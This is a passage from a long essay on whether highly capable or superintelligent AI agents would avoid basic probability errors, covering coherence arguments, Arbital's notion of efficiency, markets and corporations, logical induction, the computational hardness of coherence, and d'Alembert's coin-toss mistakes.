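The same reasoning applies to a forecaster with a credence of 0.3 in "A and B" but only 0.2 in A. Inventing an unusual taste for scandal tickets doesn't remove the conflict between the two credences. The forecaster will keep making bad choices with other tickets until one of the credences changes.

The strength of the incentive is an open question. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021, written mainly by Grace) lists conditions that roughly must hold before an agent reforms itself: it can detect the inconsistency, the realistic risk of loss is large enough to make this a priority, the risk motivates it to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. According to AI Impacts, the pressure may, for all anyone knows, often be too weak to matter.

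The conjunction fallacy is easy for an agent to detect when it has both credences in view, since it only has to notice that 30 is more than 20. If it gives the two figures months apart, in answer to different questions, it may never compare them. It may also lack the motivation to correct itself, because it could reason that each trade was good and so losing the money must have been good too. If the agent can't alter itself, its developers may be able to, but they also need to notice the error and think it worth their time to fix.

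*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) draws a more sceptical conclusion from animals and trained neural networks, which don't seem to pursue a single fixed utility function. The post describes itself as low-confidence speculation. It is also mainly about goals, and an animal with many shifting desires could still have accurate expectations about where to find food. One commenter on the post suggests that agents will tend to resolve the explicit inconsistencies in whatever they currently care about, without ever becoming utility maximisers. If that is right, an agent could stop making elementary probability errors and still have desires that don't fit a single utility function.

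Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution haven't made humans coherent, and that people still insist on the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. Other pressures may have worked against coherence, since a social animal can benefit from some hypocrisy. The human timescale is also not a reliable guide to machines, because how hard it is to remove an error depends on how easily the agent can change. A person who learns about the conjunction fallacy can't edit their intuitions, but a programmer can add a line of code that compares the two probabilities.

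## Companies, markets and chess programs: superintelligence as making no error that people can predict

Yudkowsky argues that people should not expect to predict any particular large incoherence in optimised agents. Efficiency extends this idea to all errors. An efficient agent may often be wrong, as long as nobody can predict in which direction.

### Efficient at what, and compared with whom

Arbital defines efficiency relative to an observer and within a domain. For epistemic efficiency, the kind that concerns estimates, let X be a quantity, such as next month's rainfall, and let e be the agent's estimate of it. The agent is efficient if the observer, using everything they know, expects the error to average zero:

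E(X − e) = 0.

The observer may be certain that e isn't exactly right. They just have no reason to move it up or down.

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't think of a better strategy for the agent's goals than the one it uses. Suppose someone predicts that such an agent, whose only goal is to make paperclips, will build one factory, and we can see that two would make more paperclips. Then the agent won't build just one, unless the two-factory plan has a flaw we missed or one factory is better than it looks. We can't conclude that the agent will build two, because it may have found an even better plan.

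Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing the paperclip machine as a time machine, without a mind or intentions, that checks how many paperclips would follow from each possible output and always produces the output that leads to the most. The metaphor discourages people from guessing at the machine's quirks, but it overstates how well an efficient agent must perform. A time machine would win every bet on a coin flip, while an agent that lost about half of them would still be efficient, because nobody could predict the flips any better.

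Whether an agent counts as efficient depends on the observer. The coin machine, which gives tails a 60% chance after three heads, is efficient relative to a toddler. Someone with a worse case of the gambler's fallacy might think the figure should be 70%, but that shouldn't make the machine count as inefficient, so an observer's corrections must improve the estimate. Arbital calls an agent simply "efficient" if it is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, and considers such an agent almost surely superintelligent. By that standard, an agent isn't efficient if even one person can reliably predict an error it makes.

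### Share prices and the companies behind them

The closest thing to an epistemically efficient agent today is a busy stock market. According to Arbital, no one can reliably predict 10% moves over a month in the share prices of large American companies. Prices can be badly wrong and sometimes correct sharply, but people can't reliably say in advance which ones will move or which way.

This doesn't mean that a rise and a fall are equally likely. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book about the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A price may be likely to rise a little tomorrow if there is also a small chance of a bigger fall. With an 80% chance of a 1% rise and a 20% chance of a 4% fall, an investor who always bets on a rise is right four days in five and makes nothing on average.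 Selling options can work like selling insurance against large price moves, and Arbital suggests that people who make steady money this way may similarly collect small sums for a long time and then lose everything at once.

Some investors seem to beat the market. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years by investing in Bank of America when it was in trouble. But they argue that this was one company among a huge number, and that someone who knew better than the market most of the time would get rich far faster. This is good evidence that few people know better about most prices, but it doesn't show that no one ever knows better about any price, which efficiency relative to all of humanity would require.

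Markets are accurate because people can get rich by correcting them. Companies have no such mechanism for most of their decisions. Arbital observes that a company's share price often jumps when the company fires a chief executive whom many investors had considered a mistake for years. Suppose the shares would be worth $100 under a good chief executive and are worth $80 under the present one. If investors see a 10% chance that the board will act this month, the shares should trade at 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $80 = $82. Someone who knows that the chief executive is bad, but not when the board will act, can't profit from this, because the price already reflects it. A buyer rich enough to take control of the company could, but many mistakes aren't worth the trouble.

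So the price can be efficient while the company isn't, even though many of the same people may be studying both. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that very few companies run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on the company's own results, perhaps because the forecasts tend to embarrass overconfident managers. Nobody knows how to pool people's strategies the way a market pools their forecasts. If someone did, we could pay for a nuclear reactor design at least as good as any individual's proposal.

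Arbital concludes that companies are not superintelligences. It is replying to a popular view, described in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, that they are already superintelligent agents whose goals differ from humanity's. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says that they are superintelligent "only in a limited sense". Companies come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but he reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any current human group.

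Arbital infers "not superintelligent" from "not efficient", which follows only if efficiency is *necessary* for superintelligence. The definition made it almost sufficient, but not necessary. Arbital's better argument doesn't involve efficiency. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could, because many people can work on different parts at once. But a company the size of Microsoft that took up the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than find its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov likewise won a chess game against "the World". In many domains a company is hardly better than its best employee, so it fails Bostrom's definition whether or not outsiders can predict its mistakes.

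### Better than every human, but still improvable

Whether a chess program counts as instrumentally efficient depends on the observer. An ordinary player should treat a modern program as efficient and conclude that any apparent blunder is a better move than it seems. An International Grandmaster with hours to think can't always assume this. Programs were already far stronger than any human when Yudkowsky wrote the Arbital article, but he didn't think every apparent mistake found by such a player had to be a good move.

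Efficiency is therefore a stricter standard than superhuman performance. A program needs better moves overall to beat everyone, but to be efficient it must never make a move that anyone could have improved. A program may beat champions and still have a weakness that people can learn to exploit, as amateurs have done with Go programs.

### Which probability errors break efficiency

The formula measures the bias that makes the coin machine epistemically inefficient. Let X be 1 if the next flip is tails and 0 if it is heads. After three heads the machine's estimate e is 0.6, while anyone who knows that the coin is fair expects 0.5, so E(X − e) = −0.1. The machine may still be *instrumentally* efficient if it never faces a decision that depends on coins. But if someone offers it an even-money bet and it stakes a fifth of its wealth, an observer can see that keeping the money would be a better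 strategy.

Errors without a pattern are harder to classify. A machine might add a little random noise to its forecasts, so that it gives tails 53% on some coin flips and 47% on others. Nobody can predict whether its next figure will be too high or too low, but anyone can tell once they see the figure. Arbital's definition refers to predicting errors "in advance", which suggests that the noisy machine might meet the definition. But investors know the current price when they try to predict where it will go, so the market comparison suggests that the machine does not meet it.

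If the observer does see the estimates, the conjunction fallacy always violates efficiency. Suppose the forecaster gives the minister a 20% chance of resigning and a 30% chance of resigning over a scandal. An observer who knows nothing about politics can't tell which figure is wrong, but can subtract the second from the first to get the forecaster's implied chance that the minister resigns for some other reason. That estimate is −10%, which is certainly too low because no probability is below zero.

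An agent can be efficient and still make errors that no person could foresee, and some of those errors are unavoidable. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider an agent whose intelligence is limited only by the laws of physics. It still could not predict chaotic systems such as the weather very far ahead, because small uncertainties in them grow exponentially. If the uncertainty doubles every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends forecasts by only ten days. After about ten days, present-day simulations do worse than the historical averages for the same place.

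An agent can fall back on those averages beyond its limit. In the town where it rains on three days in ten, an agent that gives a 30% chance of rain every day is efficient if nobody can tell it which days deserve a higher figure, whereas one that says 90% every day is not. The agent must still use the base rate to be efficient, even though chaos prevents it from knowing next month's weather.

### A proof by contradiction

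In a comment on Arbital's article, a reader offers a short proof that superintelligences are efficient at everything. The proof assumes that an AI will correct any bias it knows about, and that superintelligences are, by definition, better than humans at predicting the errors in their own estimates. If a human could predict an error in a superintelligence's estimate, the superintelligence could predict it too and would already have corrected it, so no error that a human could predict would remain.

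The assumption about predicting errors is true by definition only if the definition covers every task. Yudkowsky's does, but Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a superintelligence that is poor at judging itself. An agent can also be better at a task overall without being better in every instance. Suppose a machine has 1,000 biases and finds 990 of them. A person with a 5% chance of noticing any particular bias has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of noticing at least one of the remaining ten, if the chances are independent. If many people are looking, at least one of them will probably notice a bias the machine missed.

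Self-examination is also difficult because the fault may affect the search for it. If the coin machine checks its forecasts with the same intuition that produced them, they will seem fine. The proof also assumes that the superintelligence has already predicted whatever it could predict, but an agent with a great deal to do may never have considered coins.

People have also disputed the seemingly safer assumption that an AI would correct any bias it knows about. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua worries that the first AIs able to transform society will be overconfident and might build a more dangerous AI that only seems safe. One critic replied that any AI worth fearing would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and work out how to correct for it. Another commenter agreed that it would notice, but doubted that it could fix the fault without losing more in other abilities than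 it gained. This commenter added that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated.

A simple correction needn't affect an agent's other abilities. If the things it calls 90% likely happen only 75% of the time, it can say 75% instead. However, it needs to see outcomes to learn this, and a correction that works for one kind of question may not work for another. The commenter's example is the probability that a patient with crushing chest pain will have a raised level of troponin, a protein in the blood that indicates heart damage. An agent could learn to answer this without bias by checking its guesses against hospital records. To be efficient in every domain, it would have to do the same for every class of question that some human might answer better, and many of these lack good records.

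The proof is most convincing for basic errors about chance, such as the gambler's fallacy. Any machine that has read a statistics textbook has a description of that fallacy, the correct answer is easy to apply, and coin flips provide ample data. The proof is much weaker for obscure biases in subjects where results are scarce.

### Whether a superintelligence needs to be efficient

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none. He reads efficiency roughly as being smarter than humans in every way, whereas people who discuss AI are usually concerned with systems that are smarter in *some* ways. He doesn't think that a system's economic value, or the problem of making it safe, changes in kind when it becomes smarter in every way. He thinks the only thing that does change then is how hard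 it is for humans to do anything useful.

Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough cognitive power. The concept also distinguishes superintelligences from companies, and it gives a short answer to people who say that a very capable AI will do something for a certain reason when a human can already see a better way to achieve the same end. Yudkowsky conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but thought that an AI that isn't efficient in *any* domain isn't relevant, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess. That last claim is hard to reconcile with his article, which says that chess programs far surpass every human but may still not be efficient relative to the best human players.

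These are good reasons to *expect* efficiency from extremely capable machines, but they don't show that the definition of "superintelligence" should require it. The coin machine supports Christiano's side. It is inefficient because of one belief about coins, yet it would be almost as valuable, and almost as dangerous, as the same machine without that belief. Hua's overconfident AI is a less clear case. A commenter points out that overconfidence also makes an AI less capable, since it will pursue plans that are disastrous for itself.

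Christiano is willing to assume something weaker, at least as a first step: efficiency relative to an average college graduate. That would still exclude the gambler's fallacy about coins, since plenty of graduates would recognize the error, but it would allow mistakes that only a statistician would spot.

### One reality to predict

Yudkowsky and Soares have more recently given a different reason to expect capable machines to reason well about chance. They divide the work of intelligence into *prediction* and *steering*, or bringing about the outcomes one wants. Two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war steer towards different outcomes, but two excellent predictors with the same information should make similar predictions, because there is only one reality to check them against. More data and computing power may therefore correct a machine's mistaken predictions automatically, but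 they won't give it better goals.

The argument depends on scoring predictions properly. Suppose developers reward an AI in proportion to the probability it gave the right answer, and the AI thinks one of two answers is 80% likely. If it reports 80%, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (If Anyone Builds It gives 0.64, which leaves out the times when the other answer is right.) If it claims to be 100% sure, its average reward is 0.8, so training would teach it to exaggerate. The logarithmic score removes this incentive. An honest 80% scores −0.50 on average, while a claim of 99% scores −0.93.

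The logarithmic score also penalises incoherence, without a bookmaker. Suppose someone scores the minister's forecaster separately on A and on "A and B", then adds the scores. The forecaster would get a better total by saying 25% for both, whatever the minister does.

| Outcome | Score for 20% and 30% | Score for 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Resigns over a scandal | −2.813 | −2.773 |
| Resigns for another reason | −1.966 | −1.674 |
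| Stays in office | −0.580 | −0.575 |

This pressure applies only to questions that someone scores, and only to what the score measures. Developers train a language model to predict what people write, and people sometimes write that tails is due. A model that predicted such people perfectly would correctly give "tails" a high probability as their next word, even though the coin is no more likely than before to land tails.

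Prediction and steering are also less separate than the argument first suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares use Aesop's fox, which can't reach some grapes and decides they were probably sour. If the fox later refuses to buy the same grapes cheaply from a rabbit that can jump higher, its pride has biased its forecast in a direction that an observer could predict. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that good predictors have to choose which experiments to run. The dogmatic version of AIXI predicts well but never runs the experiment that would correct it.

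### Learning by getting things wrong

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025) argues that errors will continue however intelligent machines become. On this view, the important part of intelligence is knowing *how* to do things, which agents learn largely by trying and failing. Books can reduce the number of failures, but most of what is in them comes from earlier attempts, and a superintelligence trying something radically new will have none to learn from. The paper treats this as a reason for more fear, because a machine experimenting with very advanced physics might kill everyone by accident.

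One commenter replies that existing data may contain the know-how for many things that nobody has tried. Another expects mistakes to almost disappear above some extreme level of intelligence, because a superintelligence could practise in simulations. A simulation of a million identical particles needs only one particle's parameters, so it takes relatively little data to build. Simulated practice would help with many problems, but it is limited for chaotic systems, where even a simulation with perfect parameters drifts from reality if its starting point is slightly off. The same commenter makes an exception for still smarter superintelligences, because simulating one would mean building it.

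Both sides could be describing an efficient agent. The post's author doesn't expect people to recognise a superintelligence's errors, let alone predict them, and an efficient agent can still make errors of that kind. Even if a superintelligence has to learn by failing, it need not commit the gambler's fallacy, because people made that mistake long ago and wrote down the correction. A machine that had to learn everything from its own experience could still find the mistake within a few thousand coin flips if it recorded its predictions and the results.

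## A theorem and its lemma: probability errors that limited computing power makes unavoidable

An agent can correct its own gambler's fallacy by flipping coins and recording the results. Other incoherences come from having too little time to think, and every real agent, however intelligent, will have some of them. Arbital gives an example from mathematics.

### A question that contains a hint

Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a mathematical claim A is to be true, and the agent says 40%. They then ask about "A and B", where B is a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove A. Hearing about B suggests a proof to the agent, so it now says 55%. (These figures are illustrative, since Arbital gives none.) Together, the two answers break the conjunction rule.

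But the agent never held both credences at once. When it said 40%, it hadn't thought of B. By the time it said 55%, thinking about B had also raised its credence in A, and if asked about A again, it would have said at least 55%. Arbital therefore doesn't count this as a full-blown conjunction fallacy. A forecaster who thinks a minister is more likely to resign over a scandal than to resign at all does commit the fallacy, because that forecaster holds both credences at once.

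The same thing can happen with a small number. Suppose someone has five seconds to say whether 1591 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. About one number in seven of this size is prime. Only 8 numbers in every 30 aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. These include 1591 and all the primes of this size, so about half of them are prime. A credence of 49% that 1591 is composite is therefore sensible. If the question is instead whether 1591 is composite *and* equal to 37 × 43, the answer is certainly yes, because 37 × 43 = (40 − 3) × (40 + 3) = 1600 − 9 = 1591.

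It is easy to confirm that 43 × 37 is 1591 but much harder to name the prime factors of 1591, although both answers contain the same information. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) takes this example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who used it to show that someone may know a fact when asked about it in one way but not in another.

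A bookmaker could profit from the agent's change of mind. The trades are the same as with the minister, except that the bookmaker buys the ticket on A first and mentions B before selling the one on "A and B". But the bookmaker needs to know a lemma the agent hasn't thought of. The agent can also protect itself without becoming coherent, by refusing to bet on mathematics with people who may know more than it.

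### Logical omniscience

Under probability theory, a coherent agent must give every logical truth a probability of 1, even one it hasn't worked out yet, because a logical truth holds in every possibility. If A implies B, the agent must also be at least as confident of B as of A, even if proving the implication takes a million pages. Philosophers call an agent *logically omniscient* if it knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

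*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. The rules of arithmetic determine whether that digit is a 7, so a coherent agent must give the claim a probability of 1 if it's true and 0 if it's false. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would naturally say 10%, which is incoherent in either case. Observing the world won't help, because the agent lacks only the calculation.

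More thinking can settle any particular digit, but no amount of it will settle every mathematical question. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) explain that coherent credences about arithmetic would have to give probability 1 to every theorem, including every true statement about what a computer program will output. No program can calculate such credences. AIXI avoids the problem only because no computer can run it. If a superintelligence is a program on a real machine, it will have incoherent credences about mathematics, or no credences at all about many mathematical questions.

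One response is to relax the rules. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that an agent needn't respect an implication until it has proved it. The agent may then treat some impossible things as possible, so both the 10% for the digit and the 40% for theorem A become acceptable. But this rule alone is too lenient. An agent that was 99% sure of a 7 for no reason would be just as acceptable until it calculated the digit. *Inductive Coherence* makes the same complaint about requiring an agent to be coherent only in the limit, after it has thought forever. Such an agent could hold absurd beliefs about every theorem it hadn't yet proved.

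### Checking credences against one another

Coherence can be hard to achieve even when each claim is simple. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger 2019) describes a doctor who thinks that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes. Studies find each gene in 60% of patients. The doctor's hypothesis implies that patients have at least two of the genes on average, but the data give an average of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so either the hypothesis or the data must be wrong.

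The conflict appears only when the doctor considers all three figures together, because any two of them can be true together. Suppose 40% of patients lacked only the first gene, 40% lacked only the second, and 20% lacked only the third. Everyone would then have two of the three genes, and the first two genes would each be present in 60% of patients.

In general, a set of credences is coherent if it is possible to assign probabilities to the combinations of true and false claims so that each claim's credence equals the total probability of the combinations in which it is true. Three genes have 8 combinations, but a hundred claims can have about 10^30. A computer that checked 10^18 of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Better methods don't check every combination, but no published method is fast in every case.

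If the credences are coherent, though, this is easy to demonstrate. For k credences, it is enough to give probabilities to k + 1 of the combinations, and anyone can check the totals. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check in this way, and P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly from scratch. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In 1988, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved that checking coherence is *NP-complete*, which means that it is in NP and that a fast method for it would provide a fast method for everything else in NP. The result holds even for some kinds of claims whose logical consistency is easy to check.

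Applying Bayes' rule to coherent credences can be just as hard. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of causes and effects that gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its immediate causes. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) summarises two results about these networks. Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating the exact probability of an event is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating it is NP-hard too. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) proves that it is also hard to measure how inconsistent a set of conditional probabilities is, so an agent can't always quickly work out how inconsistent its own are.

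These results would matter much less if P equaled NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The question was still publicly open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) discussed what would be at risk if AI solved it. Even if P = NP, no program could be logically omniscient about arithmetic, however long it ran.

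The hardness results are also about the worst cases, which an agent may rarely meet. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) points out that the results still allow many methods that simplify particular problems. Dagum and Luby themselves later found a fast approximate method for networks with no conditional probabilities close to 0 or 1. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, observes that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the practical benefits that P = NP would bring.

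These results also don't show that being coherent always takes a lot of computing. Suppose an agent is considering a hundred basic claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others. If it picks one combination of truth values and is certain of it, it can quickly answer any question about these claims with 0% or 100%, and its answers will never conflict. But it will almost certainly be sure of many false claims. The hard part is staying coherent while giving sensible probabilities.

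And none of this excuses the standard errors. Even the doctor's mistake takes only one addition to find.

### A market in mathematical claims

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) look for a standard that is stricter than Hacking's but that a real program could meet. The traditional requirement is that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent. They agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that this is too strict, since a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the agent doesn't can guarantee a win. Their alternative, *logical induction*, protects the agent only from bookmakers whose strategies a computer can calculate efficiently.

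The setup works like a stock market. Every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent sets a price for every share, equal to its credence in the sentence. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover publishes its results. By day *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

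The bookmakers are *traders*, programs that use the prices so far to compute what to buy and sell. A trader can run for longer on later days, but its running time on day *n* can't grow faster than some fixed power of *n*.

A trader *exploits* the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem-prover proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day.

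Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem-prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but never shows which. A trader that bought ten shares of each, at 20 cents and 30 cents a share, has paid $5 for shares that must be worth at least $10.

An agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer program and prove that it meets this standard. The program combines the traders into a single firm, adding more of them each day, keeping each within a budget and giving less weight to those added later. It then searches for prices at which the firm's trades on day *n* would gain at most 1/2^n dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm's total gains therefore stay below $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never reaches 1. If any trader in the firm could make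 unlimited money, the firm could too, so none of them can.

Suitable prices exist because the rules require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. Without this rule, a trader could buy the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, profiting whatever price the agent set. A trader that moves gradually from buying to selling has some price at which it does neither, and a logical inductor learns to price such sentences very close to 50 cents.

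Garrabrant and colleagues derive many good properties from this one standard. The price of every sentence eventually settles, and the final prices are coherent. More usefully, the prices can become accurate long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but no general proof of this exists. Confirming it for the *n*th input may take far longer than *n* days. If the agent kept pricing these claims below 90 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for its proof, collect the dollar and repeat. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price the *n*th claim close to $1 by day *n*. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, it also learns to price "the *n*th digit is a 7" at about 10 cents, which classical probability theory forbids.

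Similar reasoning limits the conjunction fallacy. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that compares a sentence with its equivalent double negation, then buys the cheaper share and sells the more expensive one. A trader could do something similar with an endless series of pairs, "A" and "A and B", with a new pair each day, if it could write the pairs down efficiently. Whenever the conjunction costs *d* dollars more than A, the trader buys *d* shares of A and sells *d* shares of the conjunction. A share of A is always worth at least as much as a share of "A and B", so the trader gains at least *d*² dollars whatever is true. An error of 10 cents therefore guarantees a profit of at least one cent. If the agent made errors that large on infinitely many days, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can make them only finitely often in any such series.

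"Finitely often" could still mean a trillion times. The standard for logical inductors depends only on long-run behavior, so a logical inductor would still meet it if its prices on the first trillion days were replaced with nonsense. The table of AIXI's moves has the opposite weakness, since it needs to behave well only at the start. A definition of a superintelligence as a logical inductor would have to include a requirement about how soon its beliefs become reasonable.

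No computer can calculate, for every provable sentence and every price below $1, a day after which the sentence will always cost more than that. A computer that could do this could also work out whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible for all of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their program is not for practical use and that its runtime is "abysmal". It finds each day's prices by trying one set after another, testing each set against every combination of truth values for the sentences in the firm's trades. It also doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about.

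"Logical Induction" compares its algorithm with the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can implement but which has still influenced practical methods. Logical induction shows that an agent can have a principled standard for its beliefs without being logically omniscient. Arbital finds it plausible that advanced agents will appear to people to strictly obey some limited version of probability theory, but acknowledges a large gap in the details of that version.

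### Starting from limited resources

The computer scientist Stuart Russell judges whole programs instead of their beliefs. In their 1995 work, Russell and Devika Subramanian say a program has *bounded optimality* if no other program would achieve better results, on average, on the same computer in the same range of environments. Time spent thinking affects these results, because a program that spends too long on one decision will make others late or badly.

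A program with bounded optimality needn't be coherent. If it has to answer thousands of questions a second, searching for useful lemmas before each answer may take more time than the improvement justifies. The best possible policy could therefore lead it to say 40% and then 55%. Some psychologists explain human errors about chance in a similar way, as a side effect of judging from a few quick samples. The best program for a tiny computer could even commit the gambler's fallacy, if coins hardly ever mattered and the correction would take up memory needed for something else. That is hard to believe of a computer large enough to run a superintelligence, since the correction takes only a few lines of code.

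However, bounded optimality does not guarantee great intelligence. A pocket calculator might already run the best program its hardware allows. The standard helps distinguish errors caused by the program from errors caused by the machine's limits, but a definition of superintelligence would still need a threshold for how well the program and machine perform together.

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI would not qualify, because it has unlimited time to compute. Wang also doesn't take probability theory as the standard of good reasoning. In Wang's system, NARS, each statement has a *frequency*, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a *confidence*, which grows with the amount of evidence. With the usual settings, confidence after *w* pieces of evidence is w/(w + 1).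 Nine favourable cases out of ten give a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.91, while ninety out of a hundred give the same frequency and a confidence of 0.99.

A Bayesian can make the same distinction by spreading credence over many possible frequencies and narrowing the spread as evidence accumulates. Wang's deeper disagreement is about what counts as an error. In a 1996 paper, he argued that probability theory has limits even as a standard for how one *ought* to judge, and that an agent short on knowledge and time can be right to use some of the shortcuts that psychologists blame for human mistakes.

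This argument is convincing for theorem A, where coherence would require a search with no obvious end, but much less so for the choice between a ticket on A and a ticket on "A and B", because an agent looking at both already has the knowledge and computing power it needs.

### Which errors are still basic

It therefore makes sense to call a probability error basic if the agent could find and correct it with little computation, given its resources. The gambler's fallacy is basic for any agent that knows coin flips are independent. Base-rate neglect is also basic when the agent has the relevant figures, because Bayes' rule needs only a few multiplications and a division.

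The computing time rises quickly when an agent has to search its whole memory. A million stored credences form about 5 × 10^11 pairs, which a computer making a billion comparisons a second could check in under ten minutes. But conflicts like the doctor's appear only in groups of three or more, and there are about 1.7 × 10^17 groups of three, which would take the same computer more than five years. For theorem A, the agent doesn't even have a list to search, because the helpful lemma could be any statement.

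How easily an error can be avoided also depends on the agent. A person without a computer is right to give a 10% chance that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A machine that could calculate the digit in a fraction of a second, with a lot of money at stake, would be foolish to stop at 10%. More computing power turns excusable errors into basic ones, so a superintelligence should meet a higher standard than people do.

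Arbital's rule says that an agent could have removed any incoherence people can predict. The rule depends on what people can predict instead of how much computing the agent would need, and it fails when people have secrets. Suppose someone chooses two 300-digit prime numbers, the smaller of which ends in 3, and shows an agent only their product. They ask how likely it is that the smaller prime ends in 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so an agent that can't factor the product should say 25%. They then write down the smaller prime and ask whether it is a factor of the product *and* ends in 3. The agent does one division and says 100%.

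The agent couldn't have avoided this jump, even though the person could easily predict it. The prediction was easy only because the person began with the answer, which the agent would have had to search for. A fair test has to count the computation that search would have taken.

An agent that has answered both questions about theorem A no longer has this excuse. If someone points out that it gave 40% to A and 55% to "A and B", it can see without further mathematics that at least one figure must change. It may raise its credence in A, in which case its only fault was not thinking of B sooner. If it defends both figures, it is making the same mistake as the forecaster with the minister.

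## D'Alembert, Erdős and the Linda problem: able people who get basic probability wrong

The coin machine is imaginary, but very able people have made mistakes as elementary as its belief about tails. Jean le Rond d'Alembert, a leading eighteenth-century mathematician and co-editor of the French *Encyclopédie*, made the same one. According to *Problem 13*, a textbook chapter on the case, he insisted in 1761 that after a fair coin lands heads three times in a row, the chance of tails is "obviously" more than one half.

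### D'Alembert's three cases

D'Alembert made his better-known mistake in the *Encyclopédie* article *Croix ou Pile* ("Heads or Tails", 1754), where he asked how likely a player is to get at least one head in two tosses. The usual answer is 3/4, because three of the four combinations (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails) win. He objected that the game ends as soon as heads appears, so the first two combinations are the same case. That leaves three cases (heads, tails-heads and tails-tails), two of which win, so he put the chance at 2/3.

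His list is complete, but the cases aren't equally likely. Heads on the first toss has a chance of 1/2, while tails-heads and tails-tails each have a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The chance of winning is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The random guesser in the Two Coins Game makes the same mistake of treating every case as equally likely.

No one who accepts that the coin is fair can coherently hold d'Alembert's view. He used the same method for three tosses and got 3/4 instead of 7/8. By his count, heads on the first toss has a chance of 1/3 in the two-toss game but only 1/4 in the three-toss game, although how many tosses the players plan can't affect how the coin lands.

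Three years later, in *Gageure* ("Wager"), d'Alembert printed objections from Necker, a professor of mathematics in Geneva. The best one concerns a die with three faces, A, B and C. The player wins by rolling an A within *n* rolls. If the game stops at the first A, d'Alembert's method gives 2ⁿ − 1 winning cases and 2ⁿ losing ones, or 15 and 16 for four rolls. By that count, the player is more likely to lose than win, however many rolls they get. The true chance of winning is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is about 80% for four rolls and 99.97% for twenty.

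D'Alembert admitted that this objection deserved attention. But he still found it hard to see how the odds could be three to one when there were only two ways to win, and he went on calling the ordinary method faulty. He came close to doing what would count most heavily against the coin machine, which is keeping the answer after hearing the demonstration. Loosemore's argument suggests that someone who reasons like this should have gone wrong in many other places. Yet d'Alembert did first-rate work in mechanics and the mathematics of vibrating strings.

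Part of the explanation may be that D'Alembert had a good reason to distrust probability theory. His 1754 article also discusses a game in which Pierre pays Paul 1 écu if the first head comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds half an écu to the average payment (1 × 1/2, 2 × 1/4, 4 × 1/8), so by the ordinary rules playing is worth an infinite amount, although nobody would pay much for it. D'Alembert was right that this needed an answer, but he was wrong to let his doubt about it override a simple calculation in a much easier problem.

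### Erdős and the goats

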